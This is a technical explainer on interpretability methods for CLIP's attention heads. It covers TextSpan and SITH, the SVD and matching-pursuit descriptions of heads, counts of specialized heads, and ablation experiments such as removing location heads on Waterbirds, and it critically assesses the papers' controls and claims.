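To test whether the texts capture what the heads contribute, Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on all 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. They replaced each head's output with its projection onto the directions of the chosen texts, and replaced the MLP blocks and the earlier attention layers with their average outputs. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 texts per head.

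With 60 texts per head, the model reached 72.77% accuracy, compared with 75.25% for the unaltered model. Averaging the MLP blocks accounts for 1.13 points of this loss. The averaged attention layers and the projection onto texts together account for the remaining 1.35 points or so.

They repeated the test with two control pools of the same size, one of the 3,498 most common English words and one of 3,498 random Gaussian vectors, which correspond to no text. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either control at every list length. This is evidence that image descriptions point along directions the heads use for classification, and that common words do so less well.

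The random vectors are a fairly weak control, however. Text embeddings occupy a limited region of the joint space, which training pushed to line up with differences between images, while random vectors point in all directions. Sentences could therefore do better just because they are text embeddings, even if the ones chosen for a head described it poorly. Random mixtures of text embeddings would be a stricter control, because they would come from the same region but have no definite meaning. The common words partly address this problem because they are also text embeddings, but they differ from the sentences in form as well as content, and many describe nothing visible.

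ImageNet accuracy also reflects only information that helps distinguish 1,000 object classes, so a set of texts could miss everything a head encodes about, say, the time of day without lowering accuracy much.

### Why 60 texts are hardly a compression

Each head's outputs span at most about 64 dimensions before the reduction to 60, although Gandelsman and colleagues describe it as a reduction from 768. A head in ViT-L/14 maps each token's 1,024 numbers to 64, because the layer's width is shared among 16 heads, and then maps those 64 back to 1,024. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ is the product of these two maps, so its rank, the number of independent directions its outputs can span, is at most 64. Projecting the outputs into the joint space can't add more directions. Bias terms and the shared normalization shift can add small contributions outside this 64-dimensional subspace.

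Step 2 of TextSpan projects the candidate texts into this subspace, which has roughly 64 dimensions. Sixty texts with linearly independent projections cover 60 of those dimensions, whatever the texts mean, and 64 would cover all of them. So 64 such sentences about cheese would reconstruct the head's output as well as 64 such sentences about colour.

For comparison, $m$ random directions in a 64-dimensional space explain $m/64$ of the variance on average, however unevenly the variance is spread. The last column of the table gives the number of coefficients needed to describe one image across all 64 heads.

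| Texts per head | Average share explained by random directions | Coefficients per image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 640 |
| 30 | 47% | 1,920 |
| 60 | 94% | 3,840 |

The control pool does better than these averages because TextSpan picks the best of 3,498 random vectors in each round. At 60 texts per head, the description of an image contains five times as many numbers as its 768-number embedding. Accuracy close to the original is therefore unsurprising, though the numbers are still useful for seeing what each head contributed.

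The later entries in a 60-text list are also poor labels. By the last round, TextSpan has removed 59 directions from the 64-dimensional space, leaving about five. A random direction in the original space would keep about 28% of its length after these removals. Greedy selection favours texts that keep more, but only a small part of the sixtieth text's original embedding may remain when it is chosen.

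The comparisons using short lists are therefore the most informative, because a short list can't cover the whole subspace and the choice of texts matters. The advantage over random vectors at 10 texts per head is better evidence for the descriptions than the 72.77% accuracy at 60. But people who use TextSpan usually read the first five texts for a head, and the shortest list in the accuracy test had ten, so the test doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour those five texts account for.

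The limit of 64 also holds for the Base models, which divide a width of 768 among 12 heads. In ViT-H/14 the limit is 80, so 60 texts would compress a head's output somewhat more.

Gandelsman and colleagues made a second pool by asking ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class, without using the class name, which gave 28,767 distinct sentences. This pool gave higher accuracy than the general one with few texts per head and similar accuracy with 60. Both results fit the rank argument, because 60 texts from almost any pool cover the subspace. The gain with few texts could come from the pool's size or its content, and the test doesn't separate the two. The second pool was about eight times as large, and ChatGPT wrote its texts for the same classes that the accuracy test used.

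### Dependence on the images

TextSpan's scores are variances over a particular collection of images, so a different collection can change a head's description even when the head is unchanged. Suppose the collection in the worked example had nine images with the output (0, 1) and nine with (0, −1), but still one each with (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The variance would be 0.4 for "beach", 0.58 for "harbour" and 0.9 for "boat". "Boat" would come first, although the head produces the same output for each kind of image as before.

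For a head that records written text, TextSpan might therefore produce a list about letters from a collection full of signs and book covers, and a list about something else from landscape photographs. A property that is the same in every image contributes no variance, so a text describing it could only be chosen for some other reason. This would be true of the difference between colour and black and white if every image were a colour photograph. Running TextSpan on two different collections would show which texts depend on the choice of images. The head could also be described from its value-output matrix, which is the same for every image.

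## Describing an attention head from its weights alone

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which describes a head without running the model on a collection of images. SITH splits the head's value-output matrix into pairs of directions, with 64 pairs per head in ViT-L/14. The head reads one direction in each pair from a token and writes the other in response. SITH then describes each direction with a few phrases, usually five. It can identify which direction within a head carries red, whereas TextSpan might label the whole head "colours".

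### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j \, v_j u_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{VO}\, z = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j \,(u_j \cdot z)\, v_j$$

The second formula shows how the head processes a token $z$. For each term, the head takes the token's dot product with the reading direction $u_j$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_j$, and writes that amount of the writing direction $v_j$. All the directions have length 1. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. The strengths, or singular values, are never negative, and SVD lists them from largest to smallest. The number of terms $r$ is the rank of the matrix.

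Take a head with the two-dimensional matrix

$$W_{VO} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 2.4 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

It has two pairs:

| Pair | Reads | Strength | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0, 1) |

The token (1, 0) has dot products of 0.6 and −0.8 with the two reading directions. The head therefore writes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 along (1, 0) and 1 × −0.8 = −0.8 along (0, 1), for an output of (1.8, −0.8). Multiplying the token by the matrix gives the same output, but the table also shows that the head scales the first direction three times as much as the second.

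Researchers had already applied SVD to language models. *Traveling Words* (2023) compared the singular vectors of value-output matrices with word embeddings. It could interpret most heads in layer 11, including one whose directions mostly concerned jobs and industries, but only one head in layer 5 and none in layer 0. *Beyond Components* (2025) extends the approach to MLP layers. CLIP makes such directions easier to describe because its joint space lets researchers compare them with whole phrases.

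### Moving the directions into the joint space

A singular vector of ViT-L/14 has 1,024 numbers and a text embedding has 768, so they can't be compared directly. SITH applies the final layer normalization and the projection to each singular vector and scales the result to length 1. To reduce the modality gap, it then subtracts the average image embedding from the vector and the average text embedding from each phrase, and rescales both. The average image embedding comes from CC12M, a collection of captioned images from the web, so the method still uses some image data.

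Subtracting the average makes sense for whole image embeddings because they all share a large offset. A single writing direction may not contain that offset, in which case the subtraction adds the negative of the offset to the vector.

The projection suits writing directions better than reading directions, which have no direct path to the output. Projecting a writing direction shows its direct effect on the output, except for the error from approximating layer normalization. Gentile and colleagues find that phrases reconstruct reading directions slightly less well, and they suspect that a mismatch with the final projection is the cause.

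Some published pairs are puzzling. In head 4 of layer 23 (the last layer, since numbering starts at 0), the strongest pair reads "women" and writes "men". Taken literally, a patch showing women pushes the image embedding towards men. The paper presents such pairs as evidence that both directions share a theme, which is safer than interpreting them as input and output.

The sign of a pair is also arbitrary. *Traveling Words* points out that $(u, v)$ and $(-u, -v)$ are equally valid, because the two minus signs cancel. SITH builds its descriptions with nonnegative weights, so it describes only the direction the software returns, and the opposite direction could need quite different words.

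### Matching pursuit and COMP

SITH describes a vector with a sparse nonnegative decomposition, which approximates the vector as a sum of a few phrase embeddings with nonnegative weights. Listing the phrases most similar to the vector is simpler, but it works badly when the vector combines concepts. If a vector means "a red apple" and the vocabulary has "red" and "apple" but not the combination, the top of the list may contain only kinds of red.

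Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit builds the sum greedily:

1. Start with an empty list and set the remainder $r$ equal to the target vector.
2. Add the phrase whose embedding has the largest inner product with $r$.
3. Refit the weights of all the phrases on the list so that their sum is as close as possible to the target, with no weight below zero.
4. Subtract this sum from the target to get a new $r$, and return to step 2 until the list has $K$ phrases.

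Refitting matters because a new phrase can overlap with earlier ones, whose weights should then shrink.

Gentile and colleagues found that this procedure often puts unrelated phrases on the same list. Their variant, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), changes only step 2. For a candidate phrase with embedding $\gamma$, the score in their pseudocode is

$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \langle \gamma, s \rangle$$

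where $S$ contains the embeddings of the phrases already chosen. The second term is the candidate's average similarity to those phrases, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. It is zero in the first round, when there are no earlier choices. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary matching pursuit, and the published lists use 0.3.

Suppose the target is (0.96, 0.28, 0), a direction that is mostly red with some leather. Both methods choose "red" first, with weight 0.96, which leaves the remainder (0, 0.28, 0). The second round goes as follows:

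| Phrase | Embedding | Match with remainder | COMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "scarlet" | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0 | 0.288 |
| "leather" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Ordinary matching pursuit picks "leather" and reconstructs the target exactly. COMP picks "scarlet", even though it explains nothing beyond what "red" already explains and gets weight 0 in the refit. A reader who saw COMP's two phrases would conclude that the direction concerned only red.

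With a longer list, COMP would reach "leather" in the third round unless the vocabulary contained more terms for red. SITH's vocabulary is ConceptNet 5.5, a general-knowledge graph with 1.35 million entries, including many terms for red. For the strongest writing direction of head 8 in layer 23, SITH returns "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". The direction may well be purely red, but COMP tends to return a list like this even when it isn't.

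Some mixtures are still visible in COMP's lists. In head 0 of the same layer, the list for one direction includes "comforting drink", "steel wines" and "stainless iron", and Gentile and colleagues label the direction "steel + drink".

### Reconstruction and coherence

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with ordinary matching pursuit and with top-k, which takes the $k$ most similar phrases, using lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 phrases. They measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between each singular vector and its reconstruction. They also had GPT-5-mini, a language model, rate from 1 to 5 how well the phrases in each list fit together.

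| Method | Reconstruction | Coherence of the phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Poor, and improves little with more phrases | High |
| Ordinary matching pursuit | Strong | Low, even with 5 phrases |
| COMP | Close to the original vectors, in the paper's assessment | High |

In the paper's charts for layers 20 to 22, the fidelity scale ends near 0.7, even though the longest lists have 50 phrases. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 captures only 49% of the vector's squared length.

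Some of this shortfall comes from the projection rather than the words. The projection discards 256 of the 1,024 dimensions in the residual stream. Gentile and colleagues compare vectors in the residual stream, so they have to map each reconstruction back to 1,024 dimensions, which can't restore what was discarded. For a vector pointing in a random direction, this loss alone would limit the similarity to about 0.87. The discarded part can't affect the image embedding directly, so a description of the embedding doesn't need to cover it.

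COMP's coherence ratings are less informative than its fidelity scores, because the algorithm selects for similarity among phrases and the language model then rates much the same property. A high rating shows that the list is easy to read, but the direction may still have several meanings. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that simplifying an explanation to make it interpretable inevitably reduces its faithfulness. COMP lets users adjust this trade-off, so a cautious reader could compare its list with the one ordinary matching pursuit gives for the same vector. If the second list adds an unrelated topic with a substantial weight, the direction probably has more than one meaning.

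Gentile and colleagues also replaced the singular vectors of layer 23 with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. They report a negligible loss on all four. They suggest that the part of a vector the phrases don't capture may be noise or information irrelevant to the task.

The test can't distinguish between those two possibilities. As in TextSpan's accuracy test, the score reflects only information that helps separate the classes, so a reconstruction made from text embeddings could discard much other visual information without lowering the score. Searching for similar images would be a better test, because it compares image embeddings with one another. Also, only one of the four layers with large direct effects had its weights replaced.

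A separate experiment retrieved the CC12M images whose class token at the relevant layer was most similar to a singular vector. A vision-language model then rated from 0 to 2 how well four of these images matched the vector's phrases. SITH scored higher than TextSpan across the last four layers, even when TextSpan used ConceptNet as its pool. However, the rating prompt was lenient. It allowed symbolic and metaphorical connections, included the instruction to "be imaginative", and required only two images showing the same listed concept for the top score. Because the experiment compared each direction with the whole class token, it tests what the direction means in the residual stream rather than how much the head writes along it.

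### What the weights leave out

Describing a head from its weights removes TextSpan's need for an image collection, but the choice of vocabulary still limits the descriptions in both methods.

The weights don't show how often a head uses each of its directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose real tokens have dot products between −0.1 and 0.1 with the first reading direction and between −2 and 2 with the second. The outputs then range from −0.3 to 0.3 along the first writing direction and from −2 to 2 along the second. SVD still ranks the first pair higher because its strength is 3. TextSpan would favour a text along the second, which accounts for nearly all the variation. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that a direction's contribution also depends on the tokens and the attention weights, neither of which is in the value-output matrix.

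Recording the dot products on a varied set of images would show which pairs matter in practice. The ranking of the pairs would then depend on the images, but the phrases for each direction would stay the same.

SVD can also mix concepts that the head treats separately. If both strengths in the example were 3, any two perpendicular reading directions, with matching writing directions, would describe the matrix equally well. One choice might separate red from leather while another blended them. Strengths that are close but unequal determine the directions, but a small change in the weights can rotate them a lot. A coherent list is especially risky in these cases because it can make an arbitrary mixture look like a single concept.

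*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) uses a proof about pruning large random transformers to argue more broadly that inspecting individual weight matrices can mislead people about what a whole network does. This objection applies less strongly to SITH's descriptions of writing directions in the last layers, because those have a direct path to the embedding, than to reading directions, whose inputs depend on everything the earlier layers have computed.

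### What fine-tuning changes

Because SITH needs only weights, it can compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 for ten epochs on flowers, pets or birds. They tried both updating the matrices in full and using LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank addition to each matrix.

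They matched each head's old writing directions with its new ones and averaged their similarity, giving strong pairs more weight. The directions remained very stable under both methods. They then applied SVD to the difference between the new and old matrices and described its writing directions with COMP. Most descriptions fitted the new task. Training on flowers produced phrases such as "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia", and training on pets produced "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau".

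The criterion for a fit was generous. One relevant phrase out of five was enough, and for the flower task anything related to nature counted as relevant. If 13% of phrases drawn at random were relevant, about half of all five-phrase lists would pass by chance. COMP's phrases resemble one another, so its chance rate would probably be lower, but the original model's directions should get the same test for comparison. The specific breeds and plants are more convincing evidence than the overall share of fits.

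According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning "primarily reweights a stable semantic basis" rather than learning new features. The stability score only partly supports the claim about reweighting a stable basis, because it measures whether the directions moved and not whether their strengths changed. It also gives little weight to weak directions. If both strengths in one matched pair are twice those in another, the first pair counts 16 times as much. A new but weak direction could therefore appear without lowering the score much.

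A more direct test would compare the reading and writing directions of the difference between the matrices with those of the original matrix. If fine-tuning had changed only the strengths, the difference would be $\sum_j (\sigma_j' - \sigma_j) v_j u_j^{\top}$, which has the same directions as the original. The comparison would therefore show how much of the change was reweighting.

*Singular Value Few-shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts CLIP by training only the singular values of its matrices, which make up 0.04% of the model's parameters. With a few training examples per class, it reports better accuracy than earlier methods on 11 datasets of natural images and 10 biomedical ones. These results show that reweighting can be enough to adapt CLIP, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works by reweighting.

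## Which attention heads specialize, and how sharply

TextSpan and SITH both return lists of phrases, and a reader has to decide whether the phrases on a list share a theme. This is easy for some heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. The table shows six heads that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled, with three of the five texts that TextSpan ranks highest for each. L22H11 means head 11 of layer 22, counting both from 0.

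| Head | Label | Three of the top five texts | Texts that fit, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" | 5 |
| L22H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" | 5 |
| L23H12 | Textures | "Image with polka dot patterns", "Striped design", "Artwork with pointillism technique" | 4 |
| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" | 5 |
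| L21H11 | Geographic locations | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" | 5 |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", and the same sentence with F and T | 5 |

The text that doesn't fit L23H12 is "Photo taken in Galápagos Islands". The paper prints two different lists for this head. The one in the main text, which includes woven baskets and houndstooth, is the one the appendix gives for L22H0. Both lists are about patterns, so the label fits either one.

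Gandelsman and colleagues also mapped which image patches push a head's output towards one of its texts. For L22H13, another geographic head, the patches that contribute to "Photo taken in Paris, France" are those showing the Eiffel Tower. The map supports the geographic label better than a list of texts can, though they show such maps for only a few heads and images.

### How many heads have a clear role

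The appendix lists the top five texts for all 64 late heads but doesn't say how many heads have a clear role. The number depends on the rule. If a head counts as clear when at least four of its five texts share a theme, 32 heads are clear and 32 are not:

| Theme | Heads |
|---|---|
| Colours | L21H0, L21H9, L22H10, L22H11, L23H8 |
| Named places | L21H1, L21H11, L22H13, L23H6 |
| Kinds of scene, such as a city square or an airport | L20H6, L22H2, L23H3 |
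| Places, some named and some generic | L20H8, L21H13, L22H12 |
| People | L21H2, L21H10, L23H4 |
| Objects | L21H7, L22H3, L23H7 |
| Textures and patterns | L22H0, L23H12 |
| Animals | L22H6, L23H2 |
| Numbers | L20H4, L23H10 |
| Themes with one head each | L22H1 (shapes), L22H7 (seasons), L22H8 (letters), L23H5 (natural scenery), L23H13 (artistic and photographic style) |

Other readers would classify some heads differently. Someone who treats named places and kinds of scene as separate properties would exclude the three heads that mix them, leaving 29. "Objects" is so broad that it is barely a property. Roughly 15 of the remaining heads have three texts on one theme, and the others have at most two.

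The clear heads are concentrated near the output. Layer 20 has 3, layer 21 has 8, layer 22 has 11 and layer 23 has 10.

Some lists could look coherent by luck, because certain kinds of text are common in TextSpan's results. Of the 320 published texts, 54 name a specific place, such as a country, city or region. Dealing all 320 texts out at random, five to each head, would give about two heads exactly three named places, compared with five heads in the real lists. Fewer than one random deal in a hundred would give any head five named places, but the real lists contain four such heads. So five matching texts are strong evidence that a head's output varies with a property, while three on a common theme are weak evidence.

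### Heads without a clear role

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that an unclear head may have no coherent role, a role that the text pool doesn't cover, or a role only in combination with other heads. The published lists contain plausible examples of the second case, such as L20H13. Its five texts include both "Image taken from a distance" and "A close-up shot", along with texts about Beijing and a novelist. This head might have looked specialized if the pool had contained twenty sentences about camera distance.

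Other lists contain texts that describe hardly anything visible. The list for L23H15 begins with "Resonant harmony" and "Subtle nuance". These phrases might lie near a real visual property in the joint space, but a reader can't identify that property from the words alone.

A head with a narrow role can also have a mixed list. The list for L23H11 starts with the letters N and J and continues with "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". TextSpan picks each text by how much of the remaining variance it explains, so the two letter texts may explain most of the variance in the head's output and the other three very little. The published lists don't give the variance for each text, so L23H11 counts as unclear here, though it may specialize mainly in letters.

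The third explanation, that heads work together, needs a different kind of evidence because TextSpan describes each head separately. A researcher could add up the outputs of two or more heads before running TextSpan and see whether the combined list is more coherent than the separate ones. A computer could process all 2,016 pairs of the 64 heads, but a person couldn't read that many lists carefully.

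### Comparing six models

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* extends the comparison to three sizes of model from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. The researchers labelled five heads by hand, then had ChatGPT label the other heads in the last four layers using those five as examples. They then computed two scores.

The association score measures consistency within a head. It is the share of heads with at least three texts that match the assigned label, as judged by hand. The entanglement score measures how much labels overlap across heads, so a low score means the heads are disentangled. The paper defines it as the mean frequency at which heads have the same label, which doesn't specify the exact formula. All six published values correspond to a whole number of heads, so this score is probably also a share of heads, perhaps the share that have the same label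 as another head.

| Model | Training data | Association (higher is more consistent) | Heads that pass | Entanglement (lower is more separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 21 of 48 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp (OpenCLIP) | 0.145 | 7 of 48 | 0.520 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.354 | 17 of 48 | 0.500 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) | 0.166 | 8 of 48 | 0.541 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.453 | 29 of 64 | 0.359 |
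| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B (OpenCLIP) | 0.562 | 36 of 64 | 0.343 |

The paper concludes that larger CLIP models are easier to interpret. Both Large models do score better than every Base model on both measures. (One sentence in the paper describes OpenAI's Large model as more entangled than its smaller ones, but the paper's own numbers contradict it.)

However, almost all of the improvement in consistency within heads is in OpenCLIP's models, where the share of heads that pass rises from about 15% to 56%. In OpenAI's models, it rises from 44% in ViT-B/32 to 45% in ViT-L/14, a difference of about one head.

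OpenCLIP's rise may be partly due to the text pool. Gandelsman and colleagues added sentences to the pool after seeing patterns in their first results, and their published head descriptions are for OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. If the six-model comparison used the same pool, the pool suited that model, which has the highest association score, better than the other five.

Comparing the last four layers of each model also mixes the effect of size with that of depth, because those layers are the final third of a Base model but only the final sixth of a Large one. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, far more heads have a clear specialty in the last two layers than in layer 20. The Base models would therefore probably show less specialization in this comparison even if size made no difference. Comparing the same fraction of each network would remove this problem.

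The entanglement score also depends on how finely ChatGPT labels the heads. Two heads labelled "colours" count as entangled, but they would count as separate if ChatGPT labelled one "warm colours" and the other "grey tones". An incoherent head with an odd, unique label also lowers the score. Having more heads does not explain the Large models' lower scores, because with the same set of labels, more heads would make repeated labels more likely.

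Similar properties appear in several of the models, but in heads at different positions. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, head 7 of layer 11 retrieves images with similar colours, and head 5 of layer 10 retrieves animals. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, head 3 of layer 11 responds to weather and surroundings.

### Agreement between methods

SITH gives partly independent evidence for these labels because it analyzes a head's weights instead of its outputs on images. In *From Weights to Concepts*, SITH describes the strongest writing direction of L22H7 with phrases such as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The first four texts in TextSpan's list for the same head cover winter, spring, autumn and summer. For L23H8, SITH finds shades of red, and TextSpan finds red, green, yellow, blue, and black and white.

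SITH and TextSpan give partly similar descriptions even of L23H0, a head whose role is unclear. SITH describes one of its directions with phrases about steel and about drinks, and TextSpan's list for the head includes wood carving, woven fabric, shattered glass and food. Both suggest a mixture of materials with food or drink, so the mixture is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

But these examples were selected for the paper, and a few matching heads don't show how often the two methods agree. Both methods also use CLIP's text encoder, so if it places a phrase in a misleading part of the joint space, both lists could be wrong in the same way. Someone could measure agreement properly by shuffling the lists from all 64 heads and having people match each SITH list to a TextSpan list without knowing which heads the lists came from.

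### Choosing heads by property and testing them

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) starts with a property and looks for heads, whereas TextSpan starts with a head and looks for texts. It studies models that generate text, including Mistral-7B, a language model, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which answers questions about images. In LLaVA, it examines heads in the language model, not the image encoder.

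They replace CLIP's text embeddings with the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final internal vector into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Each row is the direction that raises one token's score. To rate a head for colour, they take only the rows for colour words and run a version of matching pursuit that handles many inputs at once. Each step adds the row whose total overlap with the unexplained part of the head's outputs is largest, ignoring sign. The head's rating is the share of variance that the selected rows explain, usually after 50 steps. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, 2024) also ranks components by their importance for a property, in vision transformers other than CLIP.

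The more useful part of *Head Pursuit* for judging specialization is the follow-up test, in which Basile and colleagues flip the sign of the top-rated heads' outputs while the model runs, so later layers respond to the change. As a control, they do the same to ten random sets of other heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top-rated set. The table shows the results of flipping 16 heads when LLaVA captions everyday photographs, as percentages of the unaltered model's values. CIDEr measures caption quality by agreement with captions written by people.

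| Property | Property words left, selected heads | Property words left, random heads | Caption quality, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18% | 115% | 91% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 132% | 98% |
| Quantity | 10% | 103% | 83% |

Most words for the chosen property disappear, but the captions otherwise stay close to the human ones. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" loses only the word "pink". This selective damage is good evidence that the heads specialize. If they had been important for everything, caption quality would have fallen sharply too.

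In Mistral-7B, flipping eight heads chosen for country names (0.8% of the total) clearly lowered scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more slowly. A simpler method, which picks the heads that give country tokens the highest average scores, found heads that mattered about equally for both kinds of question. A head can therefore contribute strongly to a property's words without specializing in that property.

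In Gemma 3, another model that takes images and text, the method's ratings initially led it to select heads that specialize in producing single letters and have nothing to do with sentiment, because many sentiment words are made of several tokens. Basile and colleagues solved this by keeping only single-token words. CLIP's text encoder turns a whole phrase into one vector, so this problem doesn't arise there, but TextSpan's results similarly depend on its pool of candidate descriptions.

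These results show that late heads in other transformers can be specialized enough for selective edits, but they don't test the heads in CLIP's image encoder. The same procedure could be used on CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues ran one intervention of this kind, averaging the outputs of heads labelled as location heads, which made a bird classifier less dependent on backgrounds. A fuller test would remove the colour heads and check whether CLIP gets worse at telling red cars from blue ones but not at telling cars from buses, then do the reverse with object heads.

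### From a shared theme to a function

Even if a head's five top texts share a theme, we can't conclude from the list that the head's function is to detect that property, or that CLIP relies on this head for it.

The label "counting" for head L23H10 goes beyond what its texts show. They mention groups of four and six, and also the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen, so the head might estimate how many things an image contains, respond to printed numerals, or do a little of both. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP is poor at counting, which is a reason to prefer a more modest label such as "numbers". Comparing the head's response to photographs of several people without numerals and photographs of a single object with a large numeral on it would separate the possibilities.

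When Basile and colleagues multiplied the outputs of 16 quantity heads in LLaVA by five, a caption about two women walking dogs changed to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". Amplifying these heads makes number words more frequent, but this doesn't show that the heads count.

Most properties also have several heads. Of the 32 clear heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, 27 share their theme with at least one other clear head, and five heads vary with colour. When several heads share a property, removing one is a weak test of whether CLIP uses that property. Suppose each of the five colour heads gives a correct "red car" caption an advantage of 0.03 over "blue car", and everything else in the network favours "blue car" by 0.05. The correct caption leads by 0.10. Without one colour head it still leads by 0.07, and it loses only after four of the five are removed. Testing the heads one at a time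 would suggest that none of them matters, even though the prediction depends on them as a group.

Basile and colleagues found something similar for textures in LLaVA. Flipping the 8 top-rated heads left accuracy on a texture dataset unchanged, and flipping 16 reduced it only to 94% of its original level. Flipping 32 reduced it to 58%, compared with 96% for random heads. They suggest that information about texture is more redundant across heads than information about the other properties they tested.

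Heads in the same group may not be interchangeable. In ViT-L/14, the lists for L21H0 and L22H11 are mostly about greys, sepia and black and white, while those for L21H9 and L22H10 include more hues such as pink and orange. The heads may handle different aspects of colour, or TextSpan may have found different parts of the same information. Measuring how strongly the heads' outputs correlate across images would help decide between these explanations.

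A single head can also carry several properties. A head in ViT-L/14 can write along up to 64 independent directions, and a list of five texts describes at most five of them. L22H8 might separate letters along its main directions and something unrelated along weaker ones. Even if a head's label is right, a user who removes the whole head to remove one property from the embedding also removes whatever else the head contributes.

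Text labels might fit smaller units better than whole heads. SITH labels each direction within a head separately. For CLIP's convolutional encoders, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* splits the contributions further, into pairs of one neuron and one head of the final attention layer. It finds that a single direction in the joint space approximates each pair well and that only a small fraction of the pairs contributes much to the output. Each pair's label needs to describe only one direction instead of dozens, but there are far more pairs than heads to label, and one property may still be spread over many pairs.

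## Editing and reusing CLIP through head and patch contributions

If a head's label is right, it should have practical uses. Replacing the outputs of heads labelled as locations with their averages should make CLIP less dependent on backgrounds, and comparing images by a colour head's output should find images with similar colours. Gandelsman and colleagues tried both, and also used patch contributions to outline objects. Later researchers edited smaller parts of the network, or found which heads to edit without using text labels.

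### Removing location heads

Mean-ablating a set $S$ of heads turns the image embedding $M(I)$ into

$$M'(I) = M(I) - \sum_{(l,h) \in S} \left( c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I) - \bar{c}^{\,l,h} \right)$$

where $\bar{c}^{\,l,h}$ is the head's average contribution over many images. As in the earlier ablations, the network doesn't run again, so no later layer responds to the change.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land. CLIP has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background is a spurious cue, and CLIP often mistakes a landbird in front of water for a waterbird.

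Suppose that for an image of a landbird on water, the heads that respond to the bird favour "landbird" by 0.04, while the location heads favour "waterbird" by 0.06. CLIP then misclassifies the bird as a waterbird. If the location heads favour neither class on average, mean-ablating them removes the 0.06 and CLIP classifies the bird correctly. But the edit can also introduce errors. If the bird heads favour "landbird" by 0.01 for a waterbird on water, CLIP classifies it correctly only because of the background, and will misclassify it after the edit.

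The researchers used TextSpan's lists to label the heads by hand, then averaged all the heads labelled as geolocation or image location. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. As a control, they averaged ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
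| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads averaged, best of five | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads averaged | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, a random edit raised worst-group accuracy by 10.0 points, compared with 25.2 for removing the location heads. In ViT-B/16, the gains were 6.7 and 11.9 points. A rise in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the removed heads encode location. Only the gain beyond that of the random edit supports the labels, and it is 15.2 points in ViT-L/14 but only about 5 or 6 in the other two models.

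The control is demanding in one way, because the best of five random draws overstates the effect of a typical draw. Some of the random sets may also have contained location heads. Ten of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 have lists dominated by places or scenes. If the random heads came from those 64, each set of ten had an 84% chance of including at least one location head. A better comparison would average many random sets that exclude location heads and match the edited heads in number and layer.

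The accuracies for the four groups give more support to the labels:

| Bird and background | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

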